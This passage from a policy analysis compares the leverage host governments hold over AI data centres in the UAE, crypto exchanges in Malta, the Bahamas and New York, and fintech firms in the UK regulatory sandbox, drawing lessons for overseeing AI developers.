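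This power does not disappear once the chips arrive, because operators have to keep replacing them. The 2025 article in Just Security estimates that the full campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 500,000 a year, it would take five years to fill. If each chip lasted five years, the first batch would need replacing just as the last one arrived. From then on, the campus would need all 500,000 chips a year simply to stay the same size:

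**2,500,000 chips ÷ 5 years of use = 500,000 replacements a year**

If the United States stopped exports at that point, the campus would lose a fifth of its chips every year, and the remaining chips would fall further behind those used elsewhere. The UAE could keep old chips running longer, but this would only slow the decline.

A complete ban would also hurt American companies, which were to own four-fifths of the chips. Washington could more easily refuse licences to G42 alone. That would leave the American tenants in place and shrink the part of the campus that the UAE can use as it likes.

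### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Washington also has legal power over American companies that operate data centres abroad. How much it can do with this power depends on the contract. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Pablo Chavez (2025) compared four Gulf deals. The two Saudi deals involve Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The table shows the deals as they stood in October 2025, when the comparison was published.

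| Deal | Who runs the computing | Who controls the buildings | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft | G42 | A binding agreement between the companies, negotiated with input from both governments |
| Stargate UAE | American companies, as planned | G42 | Only a general partnership between the governments |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds its own models | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
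| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

The contract with the most detailed safeguards, G42's agreement with Microsoft, protects the American side. G42 must screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities, and a joint committee is supposed to check every quarter that both companies are keeping their promises. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This shields Microsoft from a host that might change the terms later, as investment treaties are meant to protect mining companies.

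Humain has the most freedom in its deal with Nvidia because it will own and run everything itself, but it still needs American chips. Chavez worries that such hosts could gradually escape American oversight. An operator might add a few thousand chips, then more cooling, then another building, with no single step large enough to trigger a new review. After several years, the site could be far larger than anything American officials had assessed.

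American companies run much of the computing power outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. The researchers asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", searched by hand where the results were unclear, and reviewed every entry before including it. The list ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus.

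They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services. They weighted the projects by investment, since few owners publish how many chips they have. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of the value was 56 per cent. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11 per cent of the total value, and those operated by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent.

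No operator could be found for another 36 per cent of the value, so the true American share might be a good deal higher. American companies had about three-quarters of the value with a known operator. The figures could also overstate the American share, because Chinese projects are often secret and investment is a crude measure of computing power. Every AI project whose chips could be identified used American designs.

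The United States itself has about 54 per cent of the world's capacity. If American companies run 48 per cent of the remainder, American law has some claim on roughly 76 per cent of the total:

**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76**

Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control. Suppose the US government ordered an American company to shut down a cluster in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati authorities ordered it to keep the cluster running. The building and local staff would be within reach of the Emirati police, while the company's headquarters, bank accounts and most of its customers would be in the United States. The company would probably obey the US government, but the UAE could punish it for doing so.

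### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and claimed to show its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops.

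The war weakened the UAE's commercial offer. Before it, the country took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States. The 2026 article in Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war-damage insurance at 0.5 per cent of the capital cost. Under these assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Insurance alone would cost about $190 million a year for the $37.9 billion first phase of the campus.

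Six people told Reuters in September that UAE officials were also revising the plan for the campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. The new plans could include air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and officials were considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Two people said the first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 said that work on the campus was "progressing as planned".

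Spreading the data centres out may also change who controls them. In 2025 some observers expected American officials to want smaller sites, so that one national project could not end up with all the chips. Separate buildings would make it easier for each American company to run its own. But the UAE will have to pay for more land, power lines and protection, so it will have more to lose if its tenants leave.

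The war made the UAE a riskier place to build but a more valuable ally to Washington. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved it into the group of countries that receive the most favourable treatment under American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for American security interests, including in the war.

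The 2026 article in Just Security describes the new rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. Two law firms read it more narrowly. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that it treats advanced computing separately from most other goods. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), the company receiving the chips and everyone who will use them must be on an approved list. Local subsidiaries of American companies can apply to join the list.

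The change is still very large for a company on the list, which no longer has to wait for a licence for each purchase. American officials had used those licences to delay G42 and impose conditions on it. Washington now approves companies instead of individual shipments. It can presumably take a company off the list later, but that is a much blunter measure than delaying one order, and officials will be slower to use it. A future president could also reverse the whole rule.

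The rule does not prove that hosting gave the UAE leverage, because the campus had no working computers in July 2026 that the UAE could have threatened to switch off. The UAE did have money to invest and an alliance that mattered more than usual in wartime. The article also suggests that business ties between Sheikh Tahnoun and President Trump's family may have helped. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), the sheikh's representatives had bought 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families for $500 million. That this influenced the rule is only a suspicion, and a government could make such an investment without hosting a data centre.

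### Trading data centres for access to models

A host might prefer to ask for access to AI models instead of chips. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, favours *compute-for-access* deals, in which a country hosts data centres in return for guaranteed access to *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems available. In an interview with Reed (2026), he presents these deals as part of a division of labour between allies, in which the United States would build the models and its partners would contribute data centres, advanced manufacturing and other parts of the supply chain.

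Leicht fears that countries without frontier models of their own will suffer AI's disruption but get few of its benefits. Even a lead of a few months could matter if AI speeds up research. A country that always gets the best model first could patent new inventions, build them, and use the results to make the next ones, so its advantage would grow. Leicht concedes that a delay of a few months may matter little for now, because a new product can take two years to reach the production line.

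The alternative is for a group of allied countries to build its own frontier model. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, and another $100 billion for every six months of delay. The countries would also have to buy around three million advanced chips from the United States. He doesn't expect them to do it. A hosting deal is far cheaper, since the host contributes land and power that a developer is already looking for.

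A useful guarantee would have to specify which models it covers, how soon after their American release the host gets them, and how much computing power its users can have. It would also need a penalty, such as a right for the host to take back some of the data centre's capacity if the developer cut off access. To be secure, the host would also need the American government to sign the guarantee, because that government can stop a developer from keeping its promise. Only days before the interview, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models.

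No host is known to have such a guarantee in writing. The UAE has received some promises about access. OpenAI said in 2025 that an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free throughout the country, according to IEEE ComSoc. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and the use of AI in public services. But a company can withdraw a free subscription, and having enough capacity to run a model does not give anyone the right to use it.

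Norway is a useful comparison because it is a close American ally with cheap hydroelectric power. When OpenAI and its partners announced a data centre near Narvik in 2025, they offered Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to computing capacity. That could help a Norwegian company train or run its own software, but it would not oblige OpenAI to supply its latest model. It is also not established whether Norway has separately obtained such a promise.

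### How much the UAE can ask for

The case for the UAE's strength rests mainly on its money and its usefulness to Washington. According to the 2026 article in Just Security, the July rule should increase the country's influence over American AI policy, and the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments in return. Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will probably ask for the same treatment. The UAE has also kept some alternatives open. Its AI investment fund, MGX, has put more money into a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral.

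MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and in November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor on that scale could ask for a say in how OpenAI builds and releases its models everywhere, which a government could hardly do just by hosting data centres. The UAE could make the same investment without hosting any of OpenAI's data centres. Chavez warns that American companies might change their position on governance or human rights to keep Gulf money and customers. There is no public evidence that the UAE has asked OpenAI to change how it trains, tests or releases a model.

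Sceptics think the UAE has exchanged one kind of dependence for another. Phenomenal World describes the Gulf states as combining national investment with subordination to American companies. The UAE provides the site and much of the capital, while American companies supply the chips and the models. If the UAE fell out with these companies, it would keep the electricity, the buildings and the chips already installed, but those chips would become outdated. The UAE also relies on the United States for part of its defence, and this reliance has grown since Iran began to treat data centres as targets.

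Events so far fit the sceptical view better. Washington has made the UAE loosen its ties with China, invest in American data centres and wait for its chips. The UAE's main success, the July rule, came from Washington and did not require OpenAI to do anything. The UAE could gain more leverage once several gigawatts are running and American companies depend on them, because switching off the power would then interrupt services for customers in many countries. It has at most 200 megawatts in place, so it cannot yet threaten to do this.

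Even then, the UAE's position may be weaker than the size of the campus suggests. The 2026 article in Just Security mentions reports that the UAE promised to turn G42 into an American company, with Americans holding most of the shares. If the UAE keeps that promise, American law will apply to G42, the campus's landlord, as well as to the tenants.

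## Malta, the Bahamas and New York: three ways of hosting crypto firms

The UAE also hosts Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange runs a website where customers trade digital currencies, and it usually holds their money too. Binance's main licence is now in the UAE, as Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa reported in *Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback*. Binance announced a move to Malta in 2018, and the press still called it a Maltese company two years later.

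A crypto exchange is even easier to move than a test fleet, because it consists mostly of software on rented servers and staff who can work almost anywhere. Malta, the Bahamas and New York wrote special rules for such companies years before most governments did. Malta let them operate first and apply for a licence later. The Bahamas registered FTX, one of the largest exchanges, and hosted its headquarters. New York required a licence from any company that wanted to serve its residents, wherever the company had offices.

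### Binance's welcome in Malta

In March 2018 Japan's financial regulator was preparing to warn Binance about operating there without a licence. Binance, then based in Hong Kong, had withdrawn staff from its Japanese office and was planning a new one in Malta. Meyer reported in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance Moves to Malta* (2018) that its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called Malta "very progressive when it comes to crypto and fintech". Malta's prime minister, Joseph Muscat, welcomed the company on Twitter and said the country aimed to be a global trailblazer in regulating such businesses. Binance was reportedly advising the government on its plans for the industry.

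Malta's Virtual Financial Assets Act took effect that November. It required companies offering crypto services in or from the country to get a licence from the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA). Those already operating there could continue without one for a year, after which they had to apply or stop.

Most of the companies did not apply for a license. In the spring of 2020, about six months after the deadline, the MFSA named 57 companies that had used the transition period and then neither started an application nor reported that they had closed. Another 26 had started to apply, but the MFSA had not yet licensed any of them, according to MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop*. One of the 57 was Palladium, an exchange that had launched a fundraising scheme at the Malta Stock Exchange with Muscat present.

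The 57 are 69 per cent of those 83 companies. Christopher Buttigieg, a senior MFSA official, later said that 85 per cent had left after the transition, presumably because he also counted companies that had closed formally or given up on their applications.

The Shift News, which reported Buttigieg's figure, argues that companies exploited the unregulated period and then left. Industry sources quoted by MaltaToday blamed the regulator's high standards. Both explanations are plausible, since a year of operating without a licence would attract companies that could not meet strict terms later.

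### An office without a licence

Binance never applied for a Maltese licence and set up only back-office work on the island, according to MaltaToday. In February 2020, after a press report called the company Malta-based, the regulator said in its *Public Statement* (2020) that Binance had no authorisation and was "therefore not subject to regulatory oversight by the MFSA". Zhao agreed, writing in a reply quoted in The Block's *Binance is ‘not authorised’ to operate in Malta* (2020) that Binance was not headquartered or operated in Malta and never had been. He added that some people wrongly believed a company must have offices.

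The regulator repeated its warning in July 2021, after authorities in other countries had issued their own and complaints about unlicensed companies, including Binance, had increased. It told consumers that Binance "falls outside the MFSA's regulatory oversight", according to the text in Malta Business Weekly's *MFSA warning to the public regarding Binance*. The government had welcomed Binance three years earlier, but could now do little more than warn the public.

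A licence would have let the MFSA inspect Binance's books, impose conditions, and revoke the licence if the company broke them. Without one, the regulator could only try to prove that Binance was illegally offering services in or from Malta, which would have been hard because the company claimed to have no headquarters.

Binance also had very little to lose by leaving. Moving a back office means paying some rent and losing a few staff, and Binance's customers would not have noticed. A licence meant audits, compliance staff and difficult questions, but it offered little in return at the time, because it gave no automatic right to serve customers elsewhere in the European Union, and Malta has only about half a million people.

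Muscat could have made his welcome conditional on an application from Binance. Binance would probably have gone to another country, and Malta would have lost some publicity and a few jobs. Instead, Binance got a prime minister's endorsement during its dispute with Japan without accepting any supervision.

### When a Maltese licence became valuable

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) gave crypto companies licensed in Malta access to about 450 million people. Its rules for exchanges took effect on 30 December 2024 and introduced *passporting*, which lets a company licensed in one EU country serve customers in all the others.

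Malta gave companies that had stayed and obtained licences under its 2018 law a faster route to the new EU licences, according to Expatax's *Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)*. On 27 January 2025 the MFSA licensed two large exchanges, OKX and Crypto.com. By the middle of the year it had issued five licences, behind only Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11, by the count in CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. The American exchange Gemini later got its licence in Malta too.

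Early experience had therefore helped Malta attract business, but the regulator did not get as much out of its new position as it could have. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, reviewed how Malta had licensed one company, which it did not name. The review came out on 10 July 2025 and gave three ratings, which BusinessNow.mt summarised:

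| What ESMA examined | Rating |
|---|---|
| Staff, expertise and organisation | Fully meets expectations |
| Supervision after licensing | Largely meets expectations |
| The decision to grant the licence | Partially meets expectations |

The MFSA granted the licence while several "material issues" were still open. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers could not see why the MFSA had not used the application to make the company fix its main deficiencies first. Malta chose to be quick, although it could have asked for a lot at that point. The company had the most to gain from agreeing then, because it could not get its passport without the MFSA's approval.

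The MFSA (2025) responded to the review by stressing its experience since 2018 and ESMA's favourable overall verdict. *ESMA supports MFSA's MiCA approach*, by the Maltese law firm Mamo TCV, makes a similar case, citing the country's early start and the regulator's technical expertise. An experienced regulator may reasonably need less time to judge an application, but it may also have grown too comfortable with the industry. A review of a single file can't settle which was true of the MFSA.

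The case of OKX suggests that licensing a firm can give a host some leverage over it. Malta's anti-money-laundering unit fined the exchange about €1 million in 2025, but OKX stayed. Finance Magnates' *OKX Secures Malta Payment License After MiCA Approval* reports that it later obtained a second Maltese licence, for payments. The fine was small for a company of OKX's size, so this is only modest evidence of leverage, but Malta never had that much leverage over Binance.

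### Who should supervise a company with a passport

Every EU country now had to accept Malta's licensing decisions, and some objected. In September 2025 Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who heads the French securities regulator, accused crypto companies of "regulatory shopping" for the most lenient regulator. She said France might refuse to recognise a licence from another country, and called this an "atomic weapon" she would rather keep in reserve, according to The Standard's *France threatens to block crypto licence passporting in EU regulatory fight*.

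Under MiCA, France could block a company that Malta had licensed only by following a set process, as Ledger Insights' *Austrian, French, Italian regulators threaten to block other EU MiCA crypto firms* points out. The French regulator would first have to take its evidence to the Maltese regulator and to ESMA, and could act itself only if the problem continued.

The French regulator, the AMF, therefore also asked for a change in the law. In a joint paper with its Austrian and Italian counterparts, the FMA and Consob, it proposed that ESMA supervise the largest crypto companies directly. The three regulators warned that these companies' choices of location could weaken European regulation.

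Malta resisted. Its regulator preferred that national authorities align their methods, according to Podoprikhina's *MiCA drama*. Podoprikhina works for a law firm on the island and thinks the dispute was not really about protecting investors. The Malta Chamber, the country's main business lobby, also sent ESMA and the European Commission a paper, *Joint Authorisation / Supervision of Key CASPs by ESMA* (2025). OMFIF's *European regulators jostle for control of MiCA* (2025) also criticised the three regulators, arguing that their campaign threatened the way MiCA was meant to work.

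Both sides may have acted partly out of self-interest. Malta earns fees, jobs and taxes from companies that choose it for their passport, and ESMA has its offices in Paris. But Barbat-Layani's complaint does not depend on France's motives. A company that can apply in any of 27 countries can play them off against one another, as data-centre developers do with American counties, and most of the customers harmed by a poor decision live outside the country that made it.

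In December 2025 the European Commission proposed giving ESMA direct supervision of crypto companies, and in May 2026 it opened a wider consultation on revising MiCA. EU law made Malta's licence valuable, but it can also take away Malta's power to issue it. If the proposal becomes law, Malta will keep the companies' offices but lose most of its power over the companies.

### After the transition ended

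MiCA gave companies already operating under national rules until 30 June 2026 to get a licence. On 25 June the MFSA told those without one to stop taking new customers and prepare to close. The MFSA's *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026) gave any company that could not comply 24 hours to contact the regulator. Malta was due to repeal its own 2018 law on 3 July, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*.

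KPMG's *CASPs Grandfathering Period* (2026) reports that about 216 companies across the EU had licences by June, compared with more than 1,200 that had previously operated under national registrations. Estonia, another early host, had done much worse than Malta. It had none of the new licences in April, although 37 companies held its older ones, according to Coincub's *Europe Crypto Report 2026* (2026), an industry publication. Some applications were still in progress. Estonia had been known for cheap registration, whereas Malta had spent years examining applications, so supervisory experience seems to have mattered more than having many companies early.

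Binance tried to get its European licence in Greece. One of its chief executives said the country's workforce and security gave Greece an advantage over larger financial centres, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The company applied in January 2026 and withdrew in June, citing how long the process was taking, according to Unchained's *Binance suspends EU services by July 1*.

Two people with knowledge of the process told Howcroft and colleagues that Binance had also met resistance in Ireland and Latvia. Officials worried about its past penalties for money laundering, its complicated international structure and its appetite for risk. One source said the three countries' regulators had coordinated closely, so Binance could not find a more lenient one among them. Binance said it had applied only in Greece and had not dealt with Ireland's central bank for years. According to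 *Binance* (Rahmoune, 2026), Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, reportedly intervened against the Greek licence.

Binance warned that delays could push crypto business out of the EU. It could wait, because trading in euros made up only about 1 per cent of its volume in ordinary purchases and sales, according to an analyst quoted by The Defiant. That figure probably understates its European business, since customers there can also trade in dollar tokens, and people in the EU downloaded its app more than 4 million times in 2025. Binance evidently wanted to keep the market. Euronews' *Les régulateurs européens interrogent Binance sur ses activités sans licence* (2026) reports that in October European regulators were questioning the company's use of a limited exemption to serve customers without a licence.

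The closures are continuing. *Binance quitte la France et facturera les comptes non vidés* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Binance's French subsidiary will close all customer accounts on 31 December, and that since 29 November it has charged customers who still hold cryptocurrency there. Acting together, EU countries have been able to exclude a company that Malta could only warn people about, but they have not yet got it to change how it operates and stay.

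### FTX in the Bahamas

The Bahamas got from FTX what Malta had hoped to get from Binance. The Bahamian Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act took effect in December 2020 and required exchanges to register with the country's Securities Commission. FTX registered a local subsidiary in September 2021 and moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau, the capital. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his closest colleagues moved there too. The company spent about $250 million on Bahamian property, and Prime Minister Philip Davis attended the ground-breaking for its new campus in April 2022.

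The commission therefore had a registered company it could inspect and executives who lived nearby. FTX's property gave it little extra leverage, because investors had valued the company at $32 billion that January and it could sell its buildings if it left.

FTX failed within days of 2 November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, held much of its wealth in a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 8 November FTX stopped honouring withdrawals. The next day, an executive of FTX's Bahamian subsidiary told the commission that customers' assets had gone to Alameda.

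The commission then moved quickly:

- On 10 November it froze the subsidiary's assets and suspended its registration. The country's Supreme Court appointed a provisional liquidator at its request.
- On 12 November it had the subsidiary's digital assets transferred to a wallet that the commission itself controlled.

Hosting clearly helped here, because the commission had a court that could act the same day and the people who knew how to move the assets were in Nassau. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried there a month later at the request of the United States, which convicted him of fraud.

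The commission and FTX's new American management disagreed about how much the transfer saved. The commission valued the assets at more than $3.5 billion on the day it took them. The new management, which had put the rest of the group into bankruptcy in Delaware, said the assets had been worth $296 million. Most of the assets were FTX's own token, which hardly anyone wanted to buy by then. The freeze could not bring back the roughly $8 billion of customers' money that was already missing.

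To prevent that loss, the commission would have had to learn about the transfers to Alameda while FTX was still doing well, which would have been difficult. The main exchange company was incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda, the group had more than a hundred companies, and customers' deposits had been going into Alameda's bank accounts since before FTX came to the Bahamas. An inspector who looked only at the local subsidiary might have found nothing wrong.

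Before registering FTX, the commission could have demanded audited accounts for the whole group and proof that customers' money was kept separate from Alameda's. Bankman-Fried might have lied, as he did to investors and lenders, or moved the company to a country that required less disclosure. His leaving would have spared the Bahamas a scandal, but it is the outcome that a small country competing for a famous company is least likely to risk.

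Davis told parliament that November that his government had found no flaw in its rules that, if fixed, could have prevented the failure. John Ray, the lawyer who took over FTX, told the American bankruptcy court of "faulty regulatory oversight abroad". In 2024, after FTX had collapsed, the Bahamas replaced its law with a stricter one that includes more detailed rules on how companies keep customers' assets.

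### New York's licence and the firms that left

In June 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services introduced the *BitLicense*, a licence for companies that store, exchange or issue digital currency for New York residents. A San Francisco company with customers in Brooklyn needs one, so New York has power over companies it does not host.

Licensed companies must hold enough capital, check for money laundering, protect their systems against hackers and let the department inspect their records. They also need its written approval before introducing a materially new product. Like California's permits for self-driving cars, this requirement gives the department another chance to set conditions whenever a company wants to grow.

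The application fee was $5,000, but the legal work cost far more. Bitstamp, a European exchange, estimated its total cost at about $100,000. At least ten companies stopped serving New Yorkers around the August 2015 deadline, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift. They blocked customers in the state and did not need to move anything. ShapeShift objected on principle to collecting so much information about its users.

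Larger or more patient companies applied and waited. Circle received the first licence in September 2015, and Coinbase got one in January 2017. After three years the department had approved fewer than a dozen companies, including those with a *trust charter*, an alternative that makes a company something like a bank without ordinary loans and deposits. Critics of the licence were right that New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from and that small start-ups could hardly afford to apply. A state that mainly wanted to attract crypto companies would not have designed the licence this way.

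### The order to Paxos

Paxos, a New York company, obtained a trust charter in 2015. In 2019 it began issuing BUSD, a *stablecoin*, or digital token meant to keep a steady value, in this case one dollar. Paxos held the dollars and government bonds that backed the token, which carried Binance's name. By early 2023 about $16 billion of BUSD was in circulation, much of it on Binance's exchange.

In February 2023 the department ordered Paxos to stop issuing the token because of "unresolved issues" in how Paxos oversaw its relationship with Binance. A department spokesperson said Paxos had failed to carry out the periodic risk assessments and customer checks needed to keep out "bad actors", according to Kitco's *New York regulator orders Binance stablecoin backer to stop issuing token* (2023). Paxos stopped on 21 February and promised to redeem existing tokens for at least another year.

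Paxos was under pressure from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission as well as the department. JURIST's *New York financial regulator orders crypto firm Paxos to halt issuance* (2023) notes that the commission had sent Paxos a Wells notice, a warning that its staff were considering legal action. The commission dropped the matter in 2024, but Paxos could not have known in February 2023 that it would.

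The order had effects far outside New York because nobody else could issue the token, so its worldwide supply could only shrink. Holders could still get their dollars back, because the department had acted while the reserves were intact. The Bahamian commission acted just as decisively against FTX, but only after the customers' money was gone.

New York had much less influence over Binance itself. Binance said that it only licensed its brand and that Paxos owned and operated BUSD (Silicon UK, *New York Regulator Orders Shutdown Of Major Stablecoin*). Zhao expected users to move to other stablecoins over time (Blockworks, *Paxos to Cease Minting New BUSD and End Relationship with Binance*). They did, and Binance dropped BUSD that December after promoting alternatives, including one from a Hong Kong company. It also hinted at a wider exit, telling The Block that it would review its "other projects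 in those jurisdictions" (*Paxos will no longer issue Binance USD stablecoin*, 2023).

The American federal government did Binance much more harm. In November 2023 Binance agreed to a $4.3 billion settlement, and Zhao pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering law. Binance now says it employs about 1,500 compliance staff, and the settlement is a far more likely reason for that than the loss of one token.

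The department's own supervision had been far from perfect. Its August 2025 settlement with Paxos described years of poor checks at the company. An outside firm had identified $1.6 billion in transactions by illicit actors through Binance, yet Paxos's compliance managers kept assuring colleagues that Binance's controls were reasonable, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures*. Paxos paid a $26.5 million penalty and agreed to spend another $22 million on compliance. The strict entry terms the department set when it approved the token in 2019 had not prevented these failures, but they gave it the records it needed to find them and the power to make Paxos obey.

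### Strict terms or a large market

Paxos had good reasons to obey. If it had defied New York, it would have lost its charter and probably clients like PayPal. Other businesses can trust the token Paxos sells them partly because a demanding regulator supervises it, so the strictness that drove Kraken away helped Paxos sell its product. In August 2023, six months after the order, PayPal launched its own dollar token with Paxos as the issuer, under the same department's supervision.

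But strict terms only work this way if companies want the licence. In 2017, Hawaii told exchanges to hold cash equal to all the digital currency they kept for customers, on top of the currency itself, and Coinbase stopped serving the state. Hawaii began a trial with lighter terms in 2020, and in 2024 it stopped requiring its money-transfer licence for such companies. New York has about 20 million people to Hawaii's 1.4 million, and a far larger financial industry, including many of the banks and investment funds that crypto companies most want as customers.

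The comparison is imperfect, because Hawaii's cash rule could cost an exchange far more than New York's paperwork. But Malta's experience supports the same conclusion. Its standards after 2018 were high by the industry's account, and most companies left. When a Maltese licence came to cover the whole EU, large exchanges applied for one, even though MiCA was stricter in several respects. New York's financial importance therefore better explains why companies accepted its terms. Its strict licence explains why it had some control over them afterwards. The Bahamas also had a registered company, but its government learned about the missing money from an executive after withdrawals had stopped.

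New York's control over Paxos may not last. In December 2025 the federal bank regulator conditionally approved the company's plan to become a national trust bank. The change would put Paxos mainly under federal supervision instead of the department's, even if the company stayed in New York.

### How far AI developers resemble crypto firms

An AI developer's offices abroad are much like Binance's in Malta. OpenAI has offices in London, Dublin and Tokyo, and could close any of them without taking its models offline. Like an exchange, a developer can easily move its software and serve customers in countries where it has no staff. A government that welcomes such an office without asking for anything in return will probably have about as much influence over the developer as Malta had over Binance.

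Researchers are harder to replace than back-office staff, as Uber found in Pittsburgh. A developer that closed a large laboratory would lose some of its best people to competitors who stayed. The host of a major research centre therefore has more leverage than Malta had, although the developer can still offer its researchers jobs in another location.

The comparison with crypto doesn't hold for data centres and robotaxis, because their hosts have a kind of control over the local operation that no crypto-friendly island ever had. The owners of a $37.9 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi can't move it, and a government could cut it off from the power grid. No crypto exchange has anything similar. A robotaxi company has to use the state's roads to reach its passengers, whereas Binance could serve people in Japan from Hong Kong until the regulator noticed.

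The Bahamas' power to seize or freeze a firm's assets would help less with AI. A regulator that freezes an exchange's wallets can keep what is left for the customers, but if a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, seizing its computers won't get the copies back. A host government would have to set its conditions before the release, when the developer still needs something from it.

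## The United Kingdom's sandbox for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, tries to set its conditions while a product is still small. Its regulatory sandbox, the first in the world, opened for applications in June 2016. There were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries in 2021, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

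A British company normally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can sell a financial product, and has to say exactly how the product will work. Start-ups often prefer to try a rough version on a few customers and then change it. Few would pay for a full application just to test a product on ten people. The sandbox gives them a cheaper, limited authorisation for the test.

### From application to exit

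The FCA at first admitted firms to the sandbox in groups, twice a year. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the process in its first year. By July 2025 the FCA described the sandbox as "always open", according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

| Stage | What happens | What the FCA can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The firm shows that its product is new, good for British consumers and ready to test | A place in the sandbox |
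| Test plan | A case officer helps to design the test and the customer safeguards | Agreement to the plan |
| Restricted authorisation | The firm gets permission to serve customers, up to the volume in its plan | Permission to start, and waivers of the FCA's own rules |
| Test | The firm serves real customers, usually for up to six months, and reports on progress | Permission to continue |
| Exit | The firm submits a final report and may apply for full authorisation | Access to the wider market |

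Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point with little harm to customers. The other safeguards depend on the product. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to promise full refunds if the money went missing. One firm guaranteed to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend most of its value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the sales fell through. A qualified adviser usually had to check financial advice given by software.

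The FCA has the most detailed control during the test, when it can cap the number of customers and a case officer follows the firm closely. Once a firm gains full authorisation, the cap and the case officer's supervision end, as do any special safeguards that the FCA does not write into the new permission. The FCA can still investigate the firm, fine it, or restrict or cancel its authorisation, as it can with any other authorised firm. These powers are far greater than those Malta kept over Binance. But some firms find out during the process that their product needs no authorisation, and the FCA has little power over them after the test.

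### Whether participants raise more money

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the main evaluation. It uses data on the capital that British financial technology firms raised between the start of 2014 and the middle of 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups by then. The study covers 56 of them, after excluding large companies and firms with missing data.

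They compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, using the staggered entry dates, which ran from November 2016 to April 2019. They also compared 54 participants with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive.

Both comparisons showed that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering, or roughly $700,000 for a deal of average size. Firms also became more likely to raise any money at all. The average chance in a given quarter was 6.1 per cent, and entry added 3.1 percentage points:

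**3.1 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 0.5, or an increase of about 50 per cent**

These two results are hard to reconcile. If firms raise money 50 per cent more often and each deal stays the same size, the average amount raised should also rise by about 50 per cent. The 15 per cent figure comes from the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Because firms raised nothing in most quarters, this figure depends partly on whether amounts are measured in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues got similar results with other statistical methods, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

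The effect appeared soon after entry, peaked in the third quarter and faded after about two years. It was strongest for young and small firms. New and foreign investors also became more common. The researchers conclude that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the FCA's advice also helped.

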